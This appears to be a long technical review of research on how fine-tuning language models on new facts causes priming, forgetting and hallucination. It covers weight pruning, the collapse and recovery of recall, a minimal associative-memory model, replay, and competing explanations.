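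Discarding the top 4% reduced priming only mildly. Discarding 8% reduced the priming score in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% and left memorization largely intact. The same procedure reduced priming by about 70% in Gemma 2B and 50% in Llama 7B. Pruning therefore seems to work much better than stepping-stone rewriting in PaLM 2 and about equally well in Llama. The comparison is rough because only the rewriting experiment was limited to the strongest primers.

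The jump between 4% and 8% is strange. If each change contributed to priming in proportion to its size, removing the largest 4% should have reduced priming by more than half as much as removing the largest 8% did. Sun and colleagues seem to have chosen 8% based on the PaLM 2 results and then used it for the other models. A different percentage might suit Gemma or Llama better, and without results for more values it is hard to know how carefully a developer would have to choose.

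Pruning did not make PaLM 2 worse at predicting the next word in Wikipedia text. This rules out general damage to the model, but the test could miss more specific losses. Most words in an encyclopedia article are fairly easy to predict from the surrounding text, so a model could forget a number of facts with little effect on its average score. The pruned changes also include whatever the model learned from the seven other examples in each batch, and the Wikipedia test doesn't measure how much of the Alpaca instruction training survived.

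### Why the largest changes might matter

Sun and colleagues don't know why the method works, but their training procedure offers a partial clue. They used the Adam optimizer, which scales its steps so that a weight moves furthest when its gradient keeps pointing the same way. The inserted text was in all 20 batches, while the other examples changed each time, so the weights that moved most were probably those that the inserted text kept pushing in the same direction. This would explain why the top 15% of changes were enough for both memorization and priming. It doesn't explain why removing the top 8% should reduce priming but not memorization.

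A model that keeps only the top 15% of changes and a model that loses only the top 8% both retain the changes ranked between 8% and 15%, and the memory of the text could lie mostly there. The two experiments therefore don't establish that the model stores the text twice, once in the large changes and once in the small ones, and that only the large ones cause priming. Removing the whole top 15% and measuring memorization again would help to settle this.

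The researchers suggest a connection with differential privacy, a set of methods that limit what a trained model can reveal about any one training example. These methods clip large gradients, which caps the influence of a single example. Other researchers have found that clipping can also reduce unintended learning. The comparison is reasonable, though clipping shrinks a large update, while ignore-top-k removes it.

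Discarding large changes also has a precedent in model merging. *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (2025), a review of merging methods, describes Model Breadcrumbs, which removes both the largest and smallest changes before combining models. The aim is to reduce noise when several tasks share one set of weights. So the usual advice to keep the largest changes already had an exception, even if nobody had applied it to priming.

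### Restoring weights after learning unknown facts

No later study appears to have used either method in its original form. The closest experiments are by Ye and colleagues, who also restored heavily changed weights to their original values after fine-tuning, but measured accuracy on questions instead of priming. They used the LLaMA-3-8B models they had trained on 1,920 facts of varying familiarity. The table gives percent accuracy on questions about the same relations after they restored different shares of the weights.

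| Weights restored | Trained on facts never completed | Completed a quarter to half of the time | Completed half to three quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| 10% | 52.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.9 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 60.0 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Restoring weights helped most after training on unknown facts, where it raised accuracy by up to 10 points. It also raised accuracy on other relations, from 49.4% to 54.5% with a fifth of the weights restored. Much of the improvement seems to come from undoing excessive training. The best result in the first column, 55.4%, nearly matches the model's score after training on only 240 unknown facts with no weights restored.

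The last two rows show the danger of restoring too many weights. The collapse at 60% may happen because the old and new weights don't work together, or because the model no longer answers in the form the test requires. The original values themselves can't be the cause, since restoring every weight would give back the original model, which had lost no facts. The safe share also depended on the training data, since restoring 40% gave the best result for one model but left another almost useless.

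The two methods pick out different weights, so these results give less support to ignore-top-k than they seem to. Sun and colleagues rank weights by how far they moved, while Ye and colleagues divide that distance by the weight's original size. Suppose one weight goes from 0.00001 to 0.00011 and another from 0.1 to 0.101. The second moved ten times as far, so ignore-top-k would reset it first. Ye and colleagues would start with the other weight, which grew elevenfold while the second grew by 1%. Their ranking favours weights that were close to zero, which may be why 1% of the weights accounted for more than 70% of the total relative change.

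Ye and colleagues report that restoring weights improved accuracy even on the training questions. This generally held for facts the model partly knew. For unknown facts, accuracy on the training questions fell from 16.6% to 15.2% when they restored a fifth of the weights, a loss of about 27 of the 318 facts the model could answer. The loss is small, but the model had seen each fact only once and had learned few of them, so it remains unclear how well the method would preserve facts from longer training.

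Neither way of diluting priming has been a standard remedy for factual forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues instead tried to reduce forgetting by freezing some of the weights during training and by self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from its earlier predictions.

### Many facts, and facts in use

Sun and colleagues tested both remedies on one inserted text at a time. With thousands of new facts, the change in each weight is the combined effect of all of them. The weights that change most might be ones that many facts alter, so resetting them could efficiently remove a shared side effect. But the model might also need those weights to recall many of the facts. A test with even a few hundred facts would help distinguish these possibilities.

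The two methods also require different work. Pruning needs a spare copy of the weights and one round of sorting, but choosing the percentage to prune means measuring priming, which requires test sentences for each kind of keyword. Stepping-stone rewriting needs a capable model to write a new passage for every surprising fact, and someone has to check that the passage hasn't altered the fact. It also requires knowing which word is the keyword. In Outlandish that is always the last word, but in an ordinary document the surprising word could be anywhere.

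The largest gap is whether the model can use the fact afterwards. A pruned model could score high on memorization by completing the sentence about the strange book with "vermilion", but still answer "yellow" when asked what colour bananas are in that book. If so, the method would have reduced priming by making the new knowledge too narrow to be useful.

Slocum and colleagues tested for this by implanting the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, then asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. None of these requests mentions the claim, but a model that has absorbed it should answer differently. Models trained on thousands of varied documents usually answered differently, except when the claim was blatantly false. Models changed with AlphaEdit, which edits selected weights directly,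 mostly did not. These edits often implanted one aspect of a claim, so repeating a fact is apparently weak evidence that a model can use it.

They also found that varied documents helped models apply a claim more widely than paraphrases of it did. Passages about consequences reduced priming less than stepping stones did, but they are more like those varied documents, so they may be better for a developer who wants the model to apply the fact. Measuring priming and how widely models apply the fact in the same experiment would show whether there is a real trade-off. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measured both effects for simpler remedies. Training on fewer documents and mixing in web text each also affected how far models treated the implanted claims as true.

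## The course of training: slow learning, sudden loss and partial recovery

Accuracy after fine-tuning shows how many answers a model has lost, but not when it lost them or whether it still stores the underlying facts. To find out, researchers train small models on facts about invented people, so they know exactly what each model was trained on, and test the models every few steps. A model can lose the ability to recall old facts before it has learned any new ones, and it recovers some of them without further training on them.

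### Knowledge after a plateau

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained transformers with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The biographies state these attributes in templated sentences such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The tests use templates that did not appear in that person's training biographies, so the model can't pass by repeating a memorized sentence.

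A model that has learned how common each city is, but nothing about individuals, cannot reduce its loss below a certain level. With 200 equally common cities, that level is ln 200, or about 5.3. A loss below that level means the model has learned something about particular people. The models reached the level very quickly, then stayed there for a while before they began to learn who was born where. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

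During the plateau, the models were learning which words to attend to. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. They think until attention connects an answer to the person's name, the error on that answer spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the part of the network that represents the name.

The researchers also tested the models on people who did not appear in the training data. Soon after the plateau, as the models began to learn about individuals, their loss on these unseen people rose above the no-knowledge level. That can only happen if a model gives high probabilities to wrong answers. The models were less confident in these answers than in their answers about people in the training data, but still far too confident. So the models began to hallucinate, in the everyday sense of guessing at facts they never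 learned, as they gained knowledge and before any fine-tuning. This also makes later learning harder, because a model has to unlearn a confident wrong answer before it can learn the right one about a new person.

### Old facts go first

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on 1,000 to 16,000 new people. Its recall of the old people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The more new people there were, the worse the collapse was. The model began to learn about the new people only with longer training.

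Fine-tuning caused no sudden loss when the model had already seen the people in pre-training. This was the case in another run, where pre-training had covered all 128,000 people but 8,000 of them much more often than the rest. Fine-tuning on the other 120,000 raised accuracy on them from about 50% to almost 70%.

The model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so a failure to attend to the right words does not explain the collapse. A toy network without attention, trained to match 8,192 random keys to 30 values, behaved much the same way when it learned new pairs. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning mainly corrupts the associations stored in the feed-forward layers.

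Some of their own results suggest that the early loss of knowledge is not erasure, although they describe it that way. Even when the loss on old people had risen close to the no-knowledge level, the model still answered some questions about them correctly. In some runs with low learning rates, its recall of old people improved after the initial drop, without further training on them.

### Erased or out of reach

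Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested directly whether the old facts were still in the model. They pre-trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

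The researchers took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each for one epoch on questions about half of the people it had learned about earlier, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthplace can't be inferred from another's, so any correct answers had to come from facts the model still stored. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% in a copy from the end of fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues use the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a loss of knowledge. They attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply what the model knows to a particular task.

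Psychologists make a similar distinction between information that is available in human memory and information that a person can access (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966). The recovery test shows that most of the facts were still available, but not what had blocked access to them. The test also required retraining the model on tens of thousands of the people it had learned about earlier.

### Recovery without old examples

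Access can return without any such help. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pre-trained an eight-layer transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they assigned a random half of the possible answers to A and the other half to B, so Boston, for example, might be a possible hometown only in A. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people.

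When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

1. **Collapse.** Recall fell to 12% after about 50 steps, when the model had learned fewer than half of the new facts.
2. **Recovery.** Recall partly returned as the model learned the rest of the new facts, although the training data never included A again.
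3. **Erosion.** Recall then declined slowly, to 29% after 1,200 steps.

This transformer had no feed-forward layers. A version with them went through the same phases more mildly. Its recall of A fell to 53% at step 30, recovered to 93%, and later declined to about 75%.

Even at the first model's lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts about A. The model had started to rank B's answers above A's for everyone, rather than mixing up the people in A with one another.

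### A minimal memory that forgets and recovers

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory simple enough to analyse mathematically. It stores each fact as a key for the subject and a value for the answer. The key of fact i is

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

All facts share the direction μ, and each fact i also has its own random direction e_i. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the shared part could come from the wording of a question, such as "The hometown of ... is", and the individual part from the name. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap between any two keys, k_i · k_j, is close to α.

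The memory turns a key into probabilities in three steps:

h = W₁k, x = √d · h/‖h‖, p = softmax(W₂x)

The matrix W₁ turns the key into a hidden state h with d dimensions. Normalization then rescales h to a fixed length, as in transformers. W₂ gives each possible answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Now suppose that the memory trains on n new facts. Let δ_b be the error of new fact b, meaning the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. A gradient step changes W₁ in proportion to

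−(1/n) Σ δ_b k_bᵀ

The hidden state of an old fact a is W₁k_a, so it moves too, although the fact is not in the training data. It moves in proportion to

−(1/n) Σ (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error of the new facts. The result on the right is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. This movement is the common shift.

The shift favours the new answers because they are all in one half. At first, the memory spreads its predictions for new subjects over both halves, so the error on every new fact pushes probability towards the half with the new answers. If the new answers come from both halves, these pushes largely cancel. The hidden states still move together, but the movement doesn't favour either half.

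Some invented scores show how a fact can be hidden but not erased. Suppose someone in A comes from Boston, and the memory gives Boston a score of 9, Lima (another answer in A's half) 5, and Cairo (in B's half) 4. If the shift adds 6 to every answer in B's half, Cairo has the highest score, 10. Boston still scores higher than Lima, and it returns to the top as soon as the shift is gone.

Training eventually reverses the shift because, when the shift is large, normalization shrinks whatever is specific to each fact. Suppose that a new fact's hidden state has a shared part of length s, along the direction of the shift, and an individual part of length σ at right angles to it. The state's total length is √(s² + σ²). If σ is 3 and s grows from 0 to 4, the total length grows from 3 to 5. After normalization, the individual part is only 60% as large as it was when s was 0, although training has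 not changed it directly.

Whether that helps the new facts depends on what their individual parts favour. Let γ_sh measure how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answer over the model's current prediction, and let γ_ind measure the same for the individual direction. Together, they give the correct answer a lead of

√d (s γ_sh + σ γ_ind) / √(s² + σ²)

Training moves s in the direction that increases this lead. Taking the derivative with respect to s, with the two margins held fixed, and multiplying by the key overlap α gives the speed of the shift:

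ds/dt = α √d · σ (σ γ_sh − s γ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

At the start, γ_sh is positive, because moving towards the right half of the answers helps all the new facts. It soon drops to about zero, since the shared direction can't separate one new person's answer from another's. By then, γ_ind dominates. It is negative because the individual parts of the new facts still point to confident wrong answers, like those of the unseen people in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues. Drowning out these parts reduces the loss, so the shift keeps growing. Once the memory has learned the individual answers, γ_ind becomes positive. The shift now drowns out correct answers, so training shrinks it, and the old facts become accessible again as a side effect.

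Without normalization, the speed is α γ_sh, with no term to reduce the shift. In the simulations, the model then suddenly lost the old facts and never recovered them.

With normalization, α at 0.5 and 128 facts in each group, recall of A fell to 17% and recovered to about 55%. The recovery was incomplete partly because the force that shrinks the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear, and partly because W₂ keeps some of its preference for the new answers. With W₂ frozen during fine-tuning, recall recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

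The remaining loss comes from small movements specific to each old fact, which arise because the individual parts of the keys overlap slightly. Nothing in the equations reverses these movements, and they eventually matter more than the collapse. When the researchers removed the shared part of every training update, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the memory recalled only 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% after ordinary training.

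### Why new facts are slow to learn

The same equations help to explain why a model takes so long to learn new facts. For a new fact b, the hidden state moves in proportion to

−(1/n) δ_b − α δ̄

The fact's own error has a weight of 1/n, while the average error of all the new facts has a weight of α. With 1,000 new facts and an α of 0.2, these weights are 0.001 and 0.2, so the average error counts 200 times as much. The model quickly learns what the new facts have in common, such as which group of cities their answers belong to. It is much slower to learn which city belongs to which person.

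An individual fact won't necessarily take exactly 200 times as long to learn. Individual errors partly cancel in the average, so the shared error is usually smaller than a typical individual one, and the shared error shrinks once the model has learned the common pattern. Optimizers for language models also rescale the updates. The weight of 1/n applies to each gradient step, but a full pass through the data (an epoch) still trains on each fact once. More facts should therefore require more steps, but not necessarily more epochs.

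PaLM 2-S learned Known questions before Unknown ones, as this explanation predicts. But slow learning probably has other causes. Zucchet and colleagues trace the plateau in pre-training to the development of attention, and the minimal memory has no attention.

The theory also predicts that the collapse ends when the model has made enough progress on the individual new facts, however many steps that takes. When Palit and colleagues varied the transformer's learning rate and batch size, the lowest point of the collapse ranged from step 34 to step 100. In every run, the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by that point.

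However, that range is not a general threshold. With 125 new people instead of 500, the model had learned 89% of the new facts by the lowest point, and the collapse was shallower. In the minimal memory, the shift always peaked when γ_ind turned positive, regardless of the number of facts. The theory doesn't explain why higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

### Removing the shift

The best evidence that the shift causes the collapse is that removing the shift also removed the collapse. In the transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how fine-tuning had changed the scores of all possible answers for each fact about A. They averaged these changes over all the facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average from each fact's changes. In the version with feed-forward layers, this raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%.

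The correction is the same for everyone in A, so it can't supply any particular person's birthplace, and that information must still have been in the model. The reverse test, which kept only the average change, also produced a collapse and recovery, but the collapse was shallower. The average change apparently brings the new answers close to replacing the old ones, and smaller changes specific to each fact complete the replacement in many cases.

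The researchers had designed these transformers and their data to meet the theory's conditions, so they also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts the model already knew, such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship. In one set of runs, they taught it randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for 250 invented people. In another, they taught it 1,415 real facts about which companies make certain products. None of the new answers began with the same token as an answer to a tracked fact.

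Recall of the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%, because the training documents taught the model to complete this kind of sentence with an answer. Before, it had sometimes continued with something else even when it preferred the right answer. When the model trained on the invented people, recall then fell to 28% by step 80, when the model had learned only 3% of the new facts. It partly recovered before gradually declining again. With a set of 1,000 invented people, recall fell further and stayed low for longer. With the real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

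Palit and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the model can infer anything about the answer from the subject. It can't infer a randomly chosen employer from an invented name, but it can tell from the name of a car that the answer is probably a carmaker. A shared direction that helps the model choose the right kind of company remains useful, so training would not remove it. This explanation is still tentative, because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, such as the number of possible answers. If it is right, continued training is unlikely to bring back old answers in practice, because most real facts have subjects that hint at their answers. Kaplan and colleagues also trained on real facts, and in their runs accuracy on old facts levelled off but did not recover.

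Next, the researchers tried to remove the shift from OLMo's weights. The change in a weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each connecting one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output. If all the new facts push the weights in a similar way, the largest pattern should contain most of the shared change. They removed this pattern from the change in each of 112 matrices. For comparison, they removed a random pattern of the same size. The table gives percent accuracy.

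| New facts | Step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, largest pattern removed | Old facts, random pattern removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, largest pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

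After 400 training steps on the real products, the edit restored 24 of the 32 points of accuracy the model had lost since the start. Most of the loss therefore did not come from erased knowledge, although the model would never have recovered on its own.

The edit also removed many of the new facts, so the researchers compared the edited model with an earlier stage of ordinary training at which the model recalled equally many of them. When both recalled 66% of the facts about products, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the ordinary one 72%. When both recalled 34%, the difference was larger, 88% compared with 73%. The edit therefore preserves more old facts than early stopping does, but its advantage is much smaller than it appears in the table. The edit removes a pattern that runs through a whole matrix, while ignore-top-k resets the individual weights that changed most.

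The common shift may not explain every sudden loss. In the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, the new people apparently had attributes from the same lists as the old ones. With shared lists, the minimal memory and the small transformers forgot only gradually. The earlier experiments involved many more people and different training schedules, either of which might matter. Palit and colleagues suggest only that the shift may be one form of the lost alignment that Zheng and colleagues described.

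### Replaying old data

An obvious remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues found that it reduced the final loss and helped to restore old facts, but did not prevent the initial drop. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, replaying 20% of the old data raised final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 77%, and replaying 50% raised it only to 81%.

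The minimal memory suggests why replay helps only partly. Replaying some old facts counteracts the shift, which also protects the others. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the 128 facts in A, recall of the rest fell to a low of 50% instead of 17%. But erosion is specific to each fact, so rehearsing one person's birthplace does little to preserve another's. Final recall of the facts not replayed was 62%, compared with 54% without replay. Replaying a single fact had almost no effect, because the memory soon learned to answer it through that fact's own key, and replaying it then no longer counteracted the shift.

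Developers who fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have its pre-training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model generate its own replay data before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they penalized it for changing the probabilities it gave to the words in this text. They tested this on a 205-million-parameter model pre-trained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on mathematical text. The generated text almost eliminated forgetting and worked about as well as real pre-training data.

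It also worked for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which learned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with almost no loss on three tests of science and general knowledge. The form of the penalty mattered. When the researchers simply trained Llama to predict another model's pre-training data, it forgot more than it did without replay, perhaps because it also had to learn this unfamiliar text.

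In tests by Zheng and colleagues, accuracy on old questions reached only 19% with an older method of self-generated replay. In that method, the model had to recreate old questions and answers, and fewer than a fifth of the results were usable. Marek and colleagues needed only text that resembled the pre-training data.

Replay also makes fine-tuning faster. Without it, lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting but proportionally increases the number of training steps. Replay let Marek and colleagues use a high learning rate without much forgetting. It worked less well for very small models trained on so much text that they had little capacity left for anything new.

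These results look much better than those from the biographies, but Marek and colleagues measured the loss on general text and scores on broad tests, not the recall of individual facts. A sample of text that a model wrote itself mentions only a few of the things the model knows, so its recall of other facts could still get worse without much effect on an average score.

### A possible link to priming

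The common shift makes the answers to new facts more probable for questions about other subjects, which closely resembles priming. At the lowest point of the minimal memory's collapse, 82% of its answers about A came from the half that contained the new answers, and it favoured the ones most common among the new facts.

The equations may also explain how training on a single text could cause priming. With only one new fact, an old hidden state moves in proportion to (k_b · k_a) δ_b. If the key for a sentence about sand overlaps by 0.2 with the key for the text about joy, the sentence's hidden state moves a fifth as far towards "vermilion" as the text's does. The text's key probably overlaps more with the keys for sentences about colours than with those for sentences about jobs, which would explain why priming is weaker across themes.

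Nobody appears to have tested this link. Palit and colleagues did not measure priming, and the minimal memory doesn't explain why priming grew with memorization in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. A simple test would track the priming score of the new answers throughout an experiment like the one with groups A and B. If the common shift causes priming, the score should rise during the collapse and fall during the recovery.

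### Why one text can take hold so quickly

Sun and colleagues detected priming after showing a model a text only three times, even though individual facts are slow to learn. One difference is that their text competed with fewer examples. Their batches contained eight examples, so the text had a weight of 1/8 in each batch where it appeared. By comparison, each fact in a gradient step over 1,000 new facts has a weight of 1/1,000. Even when the text appeared only once every 20 batches, its average weight was 1/160. The other examples were also ordinary instructions, whereas hundreds of similar facts would pull the same hidden states towards different answers.

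Competition can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2-S was trained on each Unknown fact five to ten times before the early-stopping point and had still learned only a few of them. Each appearance of a fact carried less weight because it was in a batch of 128 examples, but the two studies also measured different things. The PaLM 2-S study counted a fact as learned only if the model gave the correct answer, whereas priming requires only that a word's probability rise, even if the model would still almost never write it.

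## Three explanations: a habit of guessing, lack of room, and overlapping memories

The common shift explains how a model can suddenly lose access to old facts and partly regain it. Researchers have also proposed three broader explanations for why learning new facts harms old ones. The model may pick up a habit of guessing, it may run out of room, or the new facts may interfere with stored facts about similar subjects. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of damage.

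### A habit of guessing

In 2021 Leo Gao argued in an online post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that imitation can teach a model to make things up. Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy recorded human behaviour, and supervised fine-tuning on written answers is a form of it. The problem arises when the person being copied knows more than the model. People who know an answer state it confidently and rarely ask questions. A model that copies them well will do the same, but without the knowledge that justified their confidence.

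The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let h be information that only the person has, and x what the person says. The best imitation by a model that lacks h is

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where the sum runs over everything h could be. Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of h according to how plausible the model finds it, then acting as if the model had observed it. If the model thinks there is a 40% chance that an unfamiliar singer was born in Seoul, it will say "Seoul" 40% of the time, in the tone of a biographer who has looked it up.

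John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to new facts in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, he pictured a pre-trained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it. Training a model to name the genre of *Star Wars* teaches it to read from the graph, provided the genre is there. But if the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to answer even when the graph doesn't contain the answer. Schulman also warned that a model can learn the opposite error, withholding answers that its graph does contain.

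Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, credits Schulman and spells out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who write the training answers can't tell what the model knows, so some of the answers will be new to it.
2. Training pushes the model to give these answers anyway.
3. It can do so by memorizing each question with its answer, which is harmless but of little use, because fine-tuning is supposed to teach something that carries over to other questions.
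4. What carries over from a question the model can't answer is the practice of producing a plausible answer regardless.
5. The better the model generalizes from such examples, the more it learns to make things up.

Later experiments have cast the most doubt on the claim that memorizing is harmless. PaLM 2-S lost accuracy on other questions mainly while it was memorizing the new facts.

In the comments under the post, one reader objected that in Schulman's picture the stored facts are fixed, whereas fine-tuning usually changes all the weights and may add the missing fact, as pre-training does. This objection has some force, since the models in most of these experiments eventually memorized nearly all the new facts. But the reader also assumed that pre-training doesn't teach a model to make things up, and Zucchet and colleagues later found that models already give confident wrong answers about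 unseen people during pre-training. Another reader cited OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in which supervised fine-tuning had reduced hallucination compared with the base model. A third replied that those results combined models of different sizes. These comments didn't settle the question, which required an experiment that varied how the training data treated facts the model didn't know.

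### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can reduce its loss on unfamiliar training questions without learning any of the answers, by finding the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over those questions. They call this a "blind guess" because it is the same for every unfamiliar question. They hypothesized that fine-tuning teaches the model this guess, and that the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

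They tested Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by showing the original model a few solved examples and checking how little probability it gave the right option. They prepared two training sets. In one, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but half of the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C. A model with no knowledge of the unfamiliar questions in the second set can still cut its average loss on them from 1.39 (ln 4) to 0.69 (ln 2) by splitting its probability evenly between B and C.

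Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. The two training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference.

Another test used TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short written answers. One model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, and it gave that reply more often as familiarity fell. A third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but assigned to random questions, and it gave that reply about equally often whether or not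 it was likely to know the answer. A model can therefore learn to respond in a particular way specifically when it lacks knowledge, if the training data pairs that response with unfamiliar questions.

The same happened with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3). When declining to answer also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it increasingly declined.

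These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning determines how a model answers questions beyond its knowledge. They do less to explain why a model loses facts it knew, because even the TriviaQA model trained on true answers to unfamiliar questions still answered most familiar questions correctly. To explain that loss, the guessing account must also assume that the habit of guessing spreads to questions the model could have answered.

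Some results fit the idea that the model learns a habit of guessing. PaLM 2-S became less accurate even on relations that were absent from its training data. A habit of guessing should also form quickly, because a blind guess is easier to learn than thousands of separate facts. In the experiments that Dang and colleagues describe in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, most of the loss of accuracy came in the first epoch. But in PaLM 2-S and in the models of Kaplan and colleagues, most of it came later, which is hard to explain by a habit of guessing.

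### Lack of room

The capacity explanation is that a model has a finite number of weights, so it can store only a finite amount of knowledge. If pre-training has nearly filled the model, storing new facts displaces old ones. Kaplan and colleagues associate this idea with research by Allen-Zhu and Li on how a model's knowledge capacity grows with its size.

If lack of room is the cause, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect all kinds of old facts, whatever the new ones are about. A larger model, or one that has had less training, should have more room and forget less.

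The evidence so far gives little support to the lack-of-room explanation. Zheng and colleagues restored nearly all the lost answers by retraining on other people's facts, and Palit and colleagues restored many by removing part of the change in the weights. Neither would have been possible if the new facts had displaced the old ones. Models with 8 and 32 billion parameters also lost at least as much accuracy on an unknown attribute as models with 1 to 1.5 billion did. Room may still matter for models that are close to full. Marek and colleagues found that replay worked less well in very small models trained on a great deal of text.

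The new facts also contain little information. Naming one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits (log₂ 200), so a million new facts about which country a place is in add fewer than 8 million bits. That is about 0.005 bits for each of the 1.5 billion weights in the smallest model Kaplan and colleagues used. Their main experiments on real facts used only 8,000 new ones, yet accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 points.

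### Invented places

Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation, that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects similarly. If so, the harm should depend on what the new facts are about and mainly affect stored facts with similar subjects.

The researchers compared the three accounts by teaching Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Half of the experiments used names that look real. They made these by splitting real place names into tokens, grouping the tokens by position (first, middle or last), and recombining them. "Bergadena", for example, combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. They discarded any name that matched a real place. The other experiments used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases, they assigned each place a real country at random, with roughly the same number of places per country, and every question had the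 form "Which country is X located in?"

The model learned every new fact in sets ranging from a thousand to a million, and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. When the new places had name-like names, accuracy on held-out facts about real places fell by several points even with the smaller sets, and by 39 points with a million facts. With random identifiers instead, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

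Lack of room doesn't easily explain this result, since an identifier's country takes up as much space as Bergadena's. If the model was nearly full, a million identifiers should have displaced a great deal, and if it had space to spare, lack of room can't explain the 39 points. Kaplan and colleagues also treat the result as evidence against the guessing explanation, because both kinds of place gave the model the same practice in answering questions it had no grounds to answer.

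They then tested intermediate cases by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like place with tokens of the kind found in the identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of each group were to those of real cities. The table gives the average cosine in the last layer, the average probability that a simple classifier assigned to "this is a city" based on the model's internal state, and the accuracy lost after learning 10,000 facts.

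| Subjects of the new facts | Cosine with real cities | Classified as a city | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss increased with the overlap at every step. The cosines had the same order in almost every layer and in two smaller repeats. The classifier's results are weaker evidence, because it was reliable only in the last few layers and reproduced the order in just one of the repeats.

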